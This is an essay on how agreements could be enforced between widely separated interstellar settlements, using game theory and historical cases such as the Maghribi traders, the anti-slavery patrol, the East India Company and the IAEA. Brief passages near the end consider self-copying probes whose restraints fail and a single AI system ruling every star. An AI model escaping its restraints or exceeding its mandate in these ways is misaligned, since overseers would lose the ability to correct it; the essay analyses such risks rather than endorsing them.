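Andy may not care what Earl does in 2.5 million years, but he may have other partners who are nearer. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with the member's conduct. A member who cheats one partner then loses the cooperation of others.

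Kinateder gives an example in which nearby observers help sustain cooperation when distant ones learn of a defection late. Three players each get 3 per period if all of them cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. If both of the others see the defection at once, the defector gets 1 per period afterwards, and cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 1/3. If one of them finds out a period late, the defector gets 2 during that period, and the threshold rises to 0.414. As long as at least one other player sees the defection immediately, the threshold never exceeds 1/2, however long the delay.

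This suggests that a settlement's neighbours could keep it honest even if the rest of the galaxy heard of its cheating much later. But the result depends on how much a settlement loses when one neighbour retaliates. In Kinateder's game, retaliation by one player cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2, even if the other player still cooperates. A settlement with a hundred partners might barely notice losing one, and then the delay before the others heard would matter again.

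The neighbours also have to learn of the offence. If only Earl discovers that Andy has cheated, his warning takes another 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and Andy's neighbours hear about it five million years after the cheating began. Forethought adds that the news might take even longer to reach all of Andy's potential partners. Theorists often assume that this difficulty doesn't exist. According to *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved a folk theorem for players who see only their neighbours' moves, but still assumed that everyone can communicate publicly with everyone else.

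*Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit 2003) models a world in which communication is mostly local. Traders meet their neighbours more often than distant strangers and are more likely to hear about cheating nearby, but honest trade with a distant partner brings larger gains. Without outside enforcement, traders stay honest only with partners who are close enough, and the whole community stays honest only if the world is small enough. If the world grows beyond that size, the range of self-enforcing honesty is likely to shrink, and it can become worthwhile to pay for outside enforcement. Between interstellar settlements, news of cheating can eventually reach everyone by radio, but it won't deter cheating if it arrives after the cheater has stopped caring.

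In *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, Dixit's later model places a monitor in each local market to detect cheating and report it to the other markets. Between stars, a monitor would detect cheating sooner, but the news would take just as long to travel. The other settlements would also have to trust the monitor.

Large groups can sometimes cooperate without reliable records. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe contagion strategies, in which one violation causes non-cooperation to spread through the group. This threat can deter a first violation, but carrying it out also harms people who did nothing wrong. Medieval merchants shared news of cheats with delays of months, whereas interstellar settlements would have to wait years or millennia to learn whether an accusation was true. A denial sent five years after a false accusation would reach every settlement five years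 after the accusation did.

Parties that nobody has detected might respond as well. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, models an agent that has located another and must decide whether to strike it, collaborate with it or leave it alone, without knowing who else is watching. The choice that would be best with no unseen parties remains the better one, whatever else the agent believes about them, only if the agent puts the chance that one of them acts below a threshold. That threshold is always less than one half. In a worked example about striking a known aggressor, it falls from 0.445 with two later steps to 0.039 with two hundred. Fear of unseen witnesses might therefore restrain an attacker. But in Dam's model they can also help the attacker or attack somebody who did nothing, so a victim can't count on them.

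### Collateral and instalments

If a boycott would come too late, the parties could put something at risk before they trade. Leeson (2008), in *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, argues that shared punishment breaks down in large, socially diverse populations, but signals given before trade can make widespread exchange self-enforcing. His evidence comes from trade between groups in precolonial Africa.

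Collateral is a more direct safeguard. Suppose the settlement gives its partner an asset that is worth B to it, and the partner keeps the asset on discovering a violation after L years. Adding this loss to the earlier calculation gives

B ≥ ((t − c)e^(rL) − (t − p))/r

With the same payoffs and a 1% discount rate, the partner needs no collateral for a lag of 69 years. A lag of 100 years requires an asset worth about 48 years of the settlement's income from cooperating, a lag of 200 years requires one worth about 360 years of that income, and a lag of 1,000 years requires one worth nearly 1.5 million years of it. An asset that grew in value at the discount rate would avoid this exponential increase, but few assets could grow at 1% a year for thousands of years.

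The partner also has a reason to invent a violation so that it can keep the collateral. If each side holds collateral from the other, both have something to lose, but both also have this temptation. The temptation is weaker if the collateral matters much more to its owner than to its holder, as with an archive or a sacred object. It also has to be hard to copy, which rules out most things that a settlement could store as data. A neutral holder close to both parties could act sooner, but nobody can be close to two parties that are far apart.

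The parties can also divide the exchange into instalments. Alice sends a small part of what she owes and waits for Bob's payment before she sends the next, so Bob can gain at most one instalment by cheating. But each instalment takes a round trip, so ten take 200 years between settlements ten light-years apart and 50 million years between Earth and Andromeda. If Earl and Andy instead work continuously without waiting for each other, each risks millions of years of unpaid work.

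Trading in instalments also depends on the parties not knowing which instalment will be the last. Fourny describes a game in which Alice, a baker, decides whether to hand over bread and Bob then decides whether to pay. Bob does better by not paying, so Alice, who foresees this, keeps the bread. If both know which instalment is the last, Bob has the same incentive not to pay for it, so Alice won't send it. Bob then has no reason to pay for the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier instalment, back to the first.

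### Coordinating by prediction

A different proposal is for each party to work out what the other will do and choose accordingly, without waiting for news. Decision theorists call this acausal cooperation because neither choice causes the other.

The argument relies on a computation giving the same result wherever it runs. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies of one AI system, with the same values and information, and play Fourny's prisoner's dilemma from different galaxies. Because they reason identically, they either both cooperate and get 2 each or both defect and get 1 each, which favours cooperation. The copies needn't be exact. If Bob's choice matches Alice's with probability m, she can expect 2m from cooperating and m + 3(1 − m) = 3 − 2m from defecting, so cooperation is better if m is above three quarters.

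Causal decision theorists reject this argument. In their view, Alice should consider only what her choice causes. Since her choice can't affect Bob's, she gains one unit by defecting, whatever he does. Two agents who reason this way will both defect, even if they are exact copies of each other.

Proponents suggest that a colony ship could carry faithful copies of the home government's leaders, who would take the equivalent posts in the new settlement. Alternatively, each side could keep simulations of the other's leaders and consult them about new problems. Either arrangement works without delay, but it becomes less accurate as leaders die and the two populations live through different events. Wright and colleagues expect widely separated settlements to become distinct cultures that share features only because of their common origin. Predictions would be most reliable at departure, when the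 parties need them least. Nearby settlements could exchange new copies periodically, but they would again have to wait for them to arrive. Settlements could also freeze their leaders' values, but their citizens' values might still change.

Acausal cooperation can't restrain a party that doesn't reason this way. If Bob will defect whatever Alice does, she can learn this by simulating him accurately, then defect too and get a payoff of 1 instead of 0. This protects her from exploitation in the trade, but it gives Bob no reason to change his mind. Knowing his plans also won't stop him from seizing a star or running an experiment that might trigger vacuum decay.

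Bob could also cheat on the arrangement itself by supplying a simulation of peaceful leaders and then replacing those leaders after the ship left. Alice would keep consulting the simulation until evidence of the change, traveling at the speed of light, reached her.

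## What happened when human enforcers were months away

Merchants and governments have often waited months for news of a broken agreement, though nobody has had to wait ten years. The closest thing to evidence about interstellar enforcement is how people enforced rules under those delays, and how far their agents stayed within their instructions.

### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century a group of Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, known as the Maghribi traders, did business from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid a voyage by sending goods to an agent in Palermo to sell. The agent could then report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. Letters went by ship and took weeks, or months if they missed the sailing season, so the merchant couldn't easily check the price.

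Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that the traders dealt with this by forming a coalition. Members hired only other members as agents, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated a member. If a known cheat sent out goods of his own, his agents could cheat him without damaging their reputations. This threat mattered because, as Reason's *Trading on Reputation* explains, the same man could be the merchant in one transaction and the agent in another.

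Nobody had to order the members to join a boycott. In Greif's (1993) model in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, an agent with a good name would lose future commissions by cheating, while a known cheat has already lost most of his. A merchant would therefore have to pay the cheat more to keep him honest, and saves money by hiring somebody else. In the best-known case, traders accused Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, of embezzlement around 1055. Merchants as far away as Sicily reportedly stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

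Historians disagree about how much of this happened. Nearly all the evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a Fustat synagogue where people left discarded papers that might contain the name of God. One modern collection contains 818 letters and other documents, mostly from the eleventh century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) re-examined these papers in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* and concluded that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition existed. They found traders suing in Jewish courts, forming partnerships under Muslim law and sometimes taking the same transaction to both a Jewish court and a Muslim judge. In some disputes the authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In the published version, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, but say it was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

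Greif's reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, uses a quantitative analysis of all the available primary sources to reject the claim that the traders' relations rested on law. Both sides accept that reputation helped enforce agreements, but they disagree about whether it could have done so without the backing of courts. The Maghribi traders are therefore a doubtful example of enforcement without any government.

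The traders' delays were also short by interstellar standards. A few months is a small part of a merchant's career, so the lag condition for cooperation was easy to meet. And a boycott gave them no protection against a stronger party. According to Reason, their role ended when a new ruler of Egypt banned non-Muslims from trade between Egypt and the Far East.

### The naval patrol against the slave trade

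Britain banned its own subjects from the slave trade in 1807 and then tried to stop everyone else. The Royal Navy needed a treaty that explicitly gave it the right to detain foreign ships, according to the naval history website pdavis.nl. From 1817 Britain signed such treaties with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands, and later with Brazil and others.

*Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law* (Martinez 2008) describes how the system worked. Naval officers could search a treaty partner's merchant ship if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that it carried slaves, and had to do so "in the most mild manner". They could not punish anybody and had to take the ship to a mixed court, where one judge from each country decided whether to condemn it. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose one of two arbitrators, also one from each country, to cast the deciding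 vote. Captors received a share of the prize money, which gave them a reason to search hard but also to seize ships they shouldn't.

The courts were less balanced in practice than they were designed to be. Tropical disease killed many of the judges, and Britain replaced its own more promptly than its partners replaced theirs. The Anglo-Brazilian court at Sierra Leone heard 109 cases, and British judges decided 81 of them alone. In ten others the two judges disagreed, and the arbitrator voted with his compatriot each time, so the outcome depended on which country's arbitrator was drawn by lot.

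| Mixed courts | Cases | People freed |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | more than 500 | about 65,000 |
| Havana | 50 | about 10,000 |
| Rio de Janeiro | 44 | about 3,000 |

British courts without foreign judges tried many more ships. Altogether, the navy's West Africa Squadron captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people between 1807 and 1860. Martinez estimates that in the mixed courts' busiest years, the late 1830s and early 1840s, they tried the ships from one in every five or six known slaving voyages. For voyages that set out in 1835, the share was 39%. These figures are probably too high, because the database she used draws partly on court records.

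Having the court close to the patrol saved a great deal of time. On 4 April 1840 the sloop *Wanderer*, under Joseph Denman, detained a brig near Sierra Leone, and the court there condemned it two weeks later, on 18 April. According to the *Mixed Court report on seized 'Eliza Davidson'*, the judges wrote on 24 April to the government in London, which had sent the patrol, and the letter arrived on 18 August, four months after the judgment. News of rule changes could travel even more slowly. Spain signed a stricter treaty on 28 June 1835, and its officials in Havana had still not heard of it on 10 January 1836.

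#### Disputes over the mandate

Slave traders quickly adapted to the limits on searches. The first treaties with Spain and Portugal covered only ships with captives on board, so crews that saw a cruiser coming hurriedly landed their captives or sometimes threw them into the sea. The Spanish treaty of 1835 closed this gap with an "equipment clause", which let the navy seize ships fitted out for the trade. Traffic then fell noticeably under the Spanish flag and rose under the Portuguese flag, which still had no such clause.

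The judges sometimes kept to the treaties even when that meant returning captives to slavers. British sailors captured the *Maria da Gloria* with more than four hundred captives on board and took her to Rio de Janeiro, where the court refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, not Brazilian. A prize crew sailed her back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone. The judges there found that the navy had seized her south of the equator, where the Portuguese treaty arguably still allowed the trade, and in 1834 they gave the ship and the captives back to the slavers. *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition*, which examines this case and three others, argues that the courts' power to free people depended on whether the search and seizure had been lawful, not on any rights of the captives.

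At other times the enforcers stretched the rules. The brig that Denman took in April 1840 flew the American flag and carried American papers. The United States had no search treaty with Britain, but the court condemned the brig as Spanish.

Denman, who had been a young officer in the *Maria da Gloria*'s prize crew, went further later that year. He landed at the Gallinas River, in West Africa, to rescue a kidnapped woman and her child, both British subjects. He persuaded the local ruler to sign a treaty against the slave trade, and then he and the ruler's men burned the Spanish dealers' storehouses. The *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1840* counts eight slave factories destroyed and 841 people freed.

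The government at first rewarded Denman. According to *Denman's action at the Gallinas River*, he was promoted in August 1841, and he and his men shared a bounty of £4,000. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, said that taking a wasps' nest was more effective than catching wasps one by one. After the government changed, the Admiralty heard in May 1842 that the government's legal adviser could not call all such raids strictly justifiable. Palmerston's successor, Lord Aberdeen, circulated the opinion, the news reached the slave dealers, and the trade resumed. One dealer sued Denman for £180,000, and the court did not find for Denman until 1848. In an 1844 debate recorded in Hansard, Aberdeen feared that injustice and violence by the patrol would damage the cause more than letting guilty parties escape, because Britain could not end the trade without other countries' goodwill.

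Parliament also widened the mandate. When Portugal would not agree to an equipment clause, an act of 1839 authorised British courts to condemn Portuguese slave ships without any Portuguese judge. A similar act in 1845 applied to Brazil after its treaty lapsed. Both acts rested on debatable readings of older treaties, and neither country was strong enough to resist. The United States was strong enough, and after it protested about the boarding of American ships, the British government ordered its officers in December 1841 not to interfere with American vessels, even those with slaves on board, although they could still check whether a suspicious ship was really American.

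#### How the trade ended

In the 1840s the patrol occupied between a sixth and a quarter of the Royal Navy's ships, and by one modern estimate the whole campaign cost nearly 2% of Britain's national income each year for sixty years. A select committee of the UK Parliament concluded that ending the trade by naval force was "impracticable".

Enforcement was weakest on shore, where officials in Cuba and Brazil let slavers land and sell their captives. A Havana newspaper advertised newly imported Africans in 1836. Many of the people the courts freed in those countries ended up in repeated "apprenticeships" that amounted to slavery. The trade to Brazil ended after British ships attacked slavers inside Brazilian harbours in 1850 and 1851 and the Brazilian government began to enforce its own law. The trade to Cuba ended after the United States accepted mutual searches in 1862, which removed the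 last flag that protected slavers from search and led the Cuban authorities to act. Martinez argues that neither force nor law would have been enough alone. The patrol raised the price of slaves and freed many people, but it could not end the trade without governments on shore.

### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its warehouses needed protection, and in 1661 Charles II allowed it to garrison them and to make war on non-Christian rulers where it traded, though its purpose was still limited to trade. Letters between London and Bengal took about six months, often more. Ships had to wait for the monsoon winds, so the directors could wait well over a year for a reply.

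In June 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta because he objected to the Company's new fortifications and to the way its employees abused their trading privileges. Robert Clive retook the town in January 1757. In June he defeated the nawab at Plassey, having already arranged for Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, to replace him. All this took a year, about as long as it would have taken to ask the directors for instructions and get a reply.

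The Company now had a nawab who depended on its soldiers, and it wanted him to pay for them. In 1760 it replaced Mir Jafar with Mir Qasim, who handed over the revenues of three districts. He then tried to stop the Company's employees from trading privately without paying duty, and they went to war with him. The Company won at Buxar in 1764, and in August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive told the directors to expect a clear gain of about £1.65 million a year. The news that their company had become a tax collector for tens of millions of people reached them in London in April 1766.

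At most of these steps, the Company's men in Bengal could say they were protecting trade. Trade needed forts, forts needed troops, and troops needed revenue, which took more troops to secure. Private greed was also a motive. In 1764 the directors ordered their employees to sign covenants against accepting large presents. The covenants reached Calcutta in January 1765. Mir Jafar, whom the Company had restored, died the next month. The council installed his son and took about £140,000 in presents from him before its members signed.

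#### Parliament's attempts to regain control

Parliament at first asked for a share, and from 1767 the Company paid the government £400,000 a year. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people in Bengal, while the Company kept collecting nearly as much tax as before. By 1772 the Company was nearly bankrupt and needed a loan, which finally gave ministers some leverage over it.

The Regulating Act of 1773 created a governor-general and council for Bengal, set up a supreme court in Calcutta and banned senior officials from taking presents. It also required the Company's directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue and war. The act gave Calcutta some authority over the Company's other governments in India, but in 1775 Bombay entered a war with the Marathas without Calcutta's approval.

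Pitt's India Act of 1784 put the East India Company's directors under a board of ministers. It declared schemes of conquest "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation" and barred the governor-general from starting wars without orders from London, unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to. Officials in India had to judge whether an enemy was preparing to attack, and London would learn their reasons months later. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, fought Mysore and the Marathas and took large territories from both. London replaced him but kept most of what he had conquered.

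Punishing individuals worked little better. The House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, after he came home. His trial began in 1788 and ended with his acquittal in 1795.

Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The Company had been chartered to trade, but now it only governed. The Crown took over after the uprising of 1857, 85 years after the Regulating Act. Parliament had regained control, but the people of Bengal still had a government they had not chosen.

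### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has inspectors but no soldiers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency check. Each state declares its nuclear material. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They aim to detect it within about a month if the material is unirradiated and could go almost directly into a weapon.

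The inspectors' regular access mainly covers declared material. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but needs the state's agreement. Since 1997 it has also offered an additional protocol. States that accept it let inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples.

If the inspectors find a violation, the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states' representatives, can declare the state non-compliant, report it to the UN Security Council and withdraw the agency's technical help. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force.

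North Korea tested this arrangement soon after its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency's chemical analysis pointed to several operations over a longer period, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

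The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found North Korea non-compliant on 1 April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council. In May the council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and China still abstained. The United States then negotiated separately. In a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors, and the inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The council then imposed its first sanctions, thirteen and a half years after the board's report.

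States spent nearly all of this delay deciding what to do, because those that could act disagreed or feared a war. Distance had almost nothing to do with it. The agency can send a report from Vienna to New York in seconds, and it had detected the false declaration within a year, so faster news would not have helped. The inspectors never took over anything in North Korea, and could not have, because they had no force. That kept them within their mandate, but it also let North Korea expel them.

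### What kept enforcers within their limits

Written limits held when somebody able to resist a breach noticed it. Portugal and the United States both complained that Britain was violating their sovereignty, but the British navy respected the American flag far more carefully than the Portuguese one because war with the United States would have been damaging. This should worry anyone who designs an enforcer stronger than all the parties it watches, because none of them could resist a breach as the United States could.

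Enforcers also stayed within limits when they depended on others for money and court rulings. Naval captains needed London for their ships, pay and promotion, and needed a court to condemn what they seized. A letter from London was enough to stop the raids on shore. In Bengal, by contrast, local revenue funded the Company's army, and the Company's officials could start a war and collect the revenue to pay for it before anyone in London knew. Distance helped them, but ministers who were taking £400,000 a year also had less reason to object, and Parliament did not reverse most of the conquests it had forbidden.

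Even the patrol led to colonial rule in one place. In 1851 the navy attacked Lagos and removed its king, partly to stop the slave trade there, and in 1861 Britain annexed the town. The patrol's narrow humanitarian purpose did not prevent this, since the government in London approved both the attack and the annexation.

In all these cases, any correction came from a stronger power: Parliament over the Company, London over the squadron, or a few large states over North Korea. Britain could send more ships and soldiers than the Company could raise against it. But a settlement with a whole star's output might be stronger than its founders, and so might an enforcer that controlled the settlement.

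Denman's superiors approved his raid, changed their minds and stopped others from repeating it within about eighteen months. At ten light-years, new people would probably be in charge at both ends before the first reply arrived. Most of the Company's officials hoped to retire to Britain with their fortunes, so Parliament could at least threaten them with prosecution. An enforcer that never came back would have no such reason to worry about what people at home thought of it.

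Designed agents might be better than these people in some ways, since they needn't want prize money or presents and wouldn't die of fever and leave a court half empty. But none of the four cases shows whether designers could produce an agent without such motives. The squadron's captains also disagreed about tactics and told Parliament so, whereas identical agents might not.

A patrol that catches one slave ship in five still frees thousands of people, but none of these enforcers was nearly reliable enough to prevent a galaxy-wide catastrophe.

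## Controls applied before settlers leave

Until a ship leaves the solar system, the authorities at home can inspect it, question its owners, remove equipment or refuse it permission to leave. Their orders reach even a ship near Neptune in about four hours. Once it has left, orders and pursuers have to catch up with it.

If the authorities change their minds and message a ship D years after launch, the message arrives D/(1 − v/c) years after launch, where v is the ship's speed. A message sent after one year arrives in year 2 if the ship travels at half the speed of light, and in year 100 if it travels at 99% of the speed of light. A pursuing ship takes longer. If it leaves ten years late at 0.6c to chase a ship travelling at 0.5c, it catches up 60 years after the first launch, 30 light-years from home.

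Stone adds that people in the solar system are in an unusually strong position for now, because no existing settlement could resist them. He recalls the political scientist Daniel Deudney putting the point of no return earlier, at the first self-sustaining colony on Mars. For enforcement, that seems too early, since a fleet can reach Mars in months, though a Martian colony might later launch ships without permission.

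### Banning or delaying missions

In his June 2025 post, Stone proposed banning interstellar travel until people work out how to govern a galaxy safely. Forethought also considers delaying the launch of probes, both to settle the rules and to let technology approach its limits, so that people know better which dangers to guard against.

States already have some legal basis for refusing settlers permission to leave. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires them to authorise and supervise private missions, and Haqq-Misra thinks that existing law probably applies to missions to other stars. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that any new space law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allowing it only for verified scientific purposes. The essay suggests that such a clause might meet little opposition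 today. Governments don't take rapid settlement seriously, presumably because they think it very unlikely within 10 to 30 years. Stone cites a median forecast of 2248 from the prediction site Metaculus for the first interstellar mission, but superintelligence could make it happen much sooner.

A temporary launch ban would be easier to agree on. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The interim arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But if a launch ban expired before negotiators reached an agreement, everyone who had spent the interval building ships would be free to leave on the same day.

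### Could later ships overtake early ones?

Stone doubts that the first launch would be the point of no return. A ship launched in the next couple of decades would be slow, and its passengers probably wouldn't move on to another star as soon as they arrived. A later, faster mission could catch up and invite them to join a common system of government, and he expects this to work.

In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew travels for 500 years and finds its destination already settled by people who left later and overtook them. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) uses the term "incessant obsolescence postulate" for the idea that whenever a probe leaves, a later one will arrive sooner with better equipment. It also says that the postulate must eventually stop being true.

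Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculated when that would happen. If the top speed of ships doubles every h years, and the trip would take τ years with today's ships, then somebody who waits t years before leaving arrives after

t + τ × 2^(−t/h)

years in total. The historical record, from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe, gives h as about 15 years. For a trip that takes 100 years today, the best wait is 33 years. A ship that leaves then arrives in year 55, which is 45 years ahead of one that left at once. Waiting stops helping when the trip takes less than h/ln 2, or about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, this happens at 19.6% of the speed of light. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and the planned probes that might reach such speeds weigh only grams. A mission that had to stop and negotiate with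 settlers would be much heavier.

Because no ship can travel faster than light, a follower can arrive before an earlier ship only if it leaves within d/v − d/c years of it, where d is the distance to the destination, v is the earlier ship's speed and c is the speed of light.

| Speed of the first ship | Latest follower to Proxima Centauri | Latest follower to a star 100 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
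| 1% of light speed | 421 years later | 9,900 years later |
| 10% | 38 years later | 900 years later |
| 50% | 4 years later | 100 years later |
| 90% | 6 months later | 11 years later |
| 99% | 16 days later | 1 year later |

So Stone's argument is fairly good for the primitive ships people might launch this century but poor for those of an advanced civilisation. Arriving second might still be enough if the settlers had not yet built defences. Stone concedes that the settlers might be hard to dislodge in the short term, in which case the pursuers could only offer an invitation. He also thinks that catching up would become difficult if the first settlers had begun sending out self-replicating probes.

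### Holding a ban against one defector

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects future governments to want to ban independent interstellar colonies. He imagines a strong world government that has come to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Colonies could undo all of this by outbreeding or outcompeting the people at home. But even if the government stopped every other group, a single one that escaped and kept expanding could defeat the ban. Hanson also notes that a civilisation that stayed at home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one, though he doubts that a danger perhaps a billion years away would change many minds.

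Unlike most laws, a ban on launches might not survive a few violations. If a hundred organisations could build a suitable probe, each one's chance of launching would have to stay at about one in a million per year for the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. A reader of Hanson's essay remarked that thousands of people still escaped North Korea each year, although it had the strictest emigration controls of any country.

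How easily others could spot a defector depends on the scale of the launch. Anyone who wanted to send probes to a whole galaxy at once might first surround the Sun with solar collectors. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that construction would take 20 to 60 years, partly based on Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 estimate of about 36 years. The 2013 figure leaves out the time needed to refine materials and build infrastructure. Rivals would see a project of this size within hours of its start and have years to respond. A single self-replicating probe would be harder to spot, because its owners need only one launch.

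A comment on *Space governance problem profile* lists the launch of such a probe among the few space problems that call for a universal treaty, like those on nuclear and biological weapons. North Korea joined the nuclear treaty but still built a bomb. A launch ban would need no enforcer at the destination, and governments would have offenders within reach. But they would have to inspect every place in the solar system where someone could build a probe, for as long as the ban lasted, and be willing to use force.

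### A constitution adopted before departure

In a comment on Stone's post, Ord wrote that he had long felt humanity would want to bind all its settlements to a common constitution, which settlers would have to accept before leaving. It would forbid hostile acts against other settlements, preparing advanced weapons for such acts, and "inappropriate" seizures of territory.

A common text would help neighbours act together because they would already have agreed on what counts as a violation, but it would give the settlers' descendants no new reason to obey. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. By that rule, a ship's constitution would expire before the ship reached Proxima Centauri, a journey of 21 years at a fifth of the speed of light.

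Even loyal descendants would have to interpret the text. For example, a powerful laser could be a weapon or a means of launching probes, and the only court near enough to rule on it would belong to the settlement that built it. The East India Company's officials had similar discretion when the law let them fight any enemy who was preparing to attack, because they judged whether an enemy was doing so. Amendments would add to the confusion, because settlements ten light-years apart would learn of each other's ratifications at least ten years late. They could follow different versions while each sincerely claimed that its own was current.

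The authorities could send officials with the settlers to uphold the constitution. A reader of *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* imagined a governor with a garrison in every system, and asked why they would obey a distant government if supplies and replacements took generations to arrive. The authorities could also choose settlers who believe in the rules, but the settlers' children may not. Stone suggests putting the same AI system in charge of every star and sending it updates from one centre, though he admits that the centre would be a dangerous single point of failure. Forethought likewise expects that advanced AI could make commitments binding indefinitely. In either case, the AI would bind the settlers' descendants, which a constitution alone would not do.

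### Settlements without dangerous capacities

The authorities might send out only settlements that couldn't start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, rather than rely on settlers' promises. This eases Ord's requirement. If only 10,000 of 100 billion systems could start such a catastrophe, the highest acceptable risk from each of them rises from one in ten trillion per century to one in a million. Ord listed four ways to limit a settlement.

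One option is to send only machines, which could use a star's energy to produce happiness directly or store the energy for later. Nobody there could rebel or start a dangerous experiment out of curiosity. But the machines would control the star's entire output, and the senders would have to be sure that neither faults nor slow changes in the software would divert them to another purpose.

**Low technology.** People could live comfortably without advanced science, but it would be difficult to keep them from developing it. By Heller's figures, people took 211 years to go from a locomotive moving at about one metre per second to a probe moving at 17,000 metres per second. Descendants of a spacefaring civilisation would know, at least from legend, that such machines were possible, and might develop them faster. Somebody would have to watch for this and stop it, perhaps by denying people medicines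 or tools they badly wanted.

**Virtual worlds.** People could live in simulations that machines maintain, with no way to affect anything outside. Stone sees few practical obstacles if digital minds can be conscious, which he believes but others dispute. The inhabitants could have as much simulated technology as they liked. Their safety would depend completely on the machines, which could alter their world or make them miserable without anyone else finding out.

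**Guardrails.** People could keep their technology and accept several independent layers of protection against every known way of starting a catastrophe. This preserves the most freedom, but the designers have to know the dangers in advance, and Stone guesses that his own list covers less than half of them. He also suggests capping each civilisation's resources below what a catastrophe would require. If vacuum decay needed the energy of many stars, limiting each civilisation to one star would prevent it, unless several pooled their resources. A cap would do little against self-replicating probes, which can start small.

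### Bringing resources home

Some people conclude that governments shouldn't found settlements at all. They argue that no government in the solar system could control a settlement beyond the nearest handful of stars, so founding one means giving up control of whatever it uses. A government might prefer to send machines that gather resources and ship them back, provided that the machines either can't found a self-sufficient settlement or can be relied on not to. The claim that distant settlements can't be controlled looks sound for any government that works by sending orders. But a government that could permanently fix a settlement's values before departure would have less reason to insist on direct control.

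Transporting fusion fuel at high speed takes much of the energy the fuel can supply. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the fuel's mass as energy. Accelerating the fuel to a tenth of the speed of light takes energy equal to about 0.5% of its mass, which is more than two thirds of the energy released, before counting the energy needed to slow it down. At 1% of the speed of light, the trip takes less than a hundredth of the energy released, but fuel from ten light-years away takes a thousand years to arrive. A government willing to wait that long could make such shipments work.

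The government would still have to police the machines. A probe that can mine a planet, build launchers and copy itself has nearly everything a settlement needs except people. Copying is the most worrying of these abilities. If one copy in a billion had damaged restraints, a fleet of 100 billion would include about a hundred such probes, and some of those might copy themselves. The government could forbid copying and send every machine from home, but collection would then be far slower.

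The cargo is also dangerous. One tonne moving at 1% of the speed of light carries as much energy as a one-megaton bomb, and these machines would be aiming a steady stream of cargo at the solar system. If the machines were ten light-years from their senders, the senders could not correct a fault in the machines' aim for at least twenty years after it happened. Bringing everything home also leaves civilisation in one place, where a single disaster or tyrant could ruin it.

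### Expanding in steps

A commenter on Forethought's proposal prefers experimenting to planning everything in advance. Society would increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat, rather than give each person a ten-billionth of the reachable universe at once. The commenter estimates that about nine such steps would bring people to their share of the Sun's full output. That estimate fits if the starting point is all the sunlight that falls on Earth, but starting from the power humanity generates today would take between thirteen and fourteen steps.

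To test how delay affects treaties, two habitats in the solar system could agree to hold every message between them for ten years while observers watched whether their treaties survived. If a treaty failed, help would be hours or months away. But the residents would know that, and might behave better than settlers nobody could reach.

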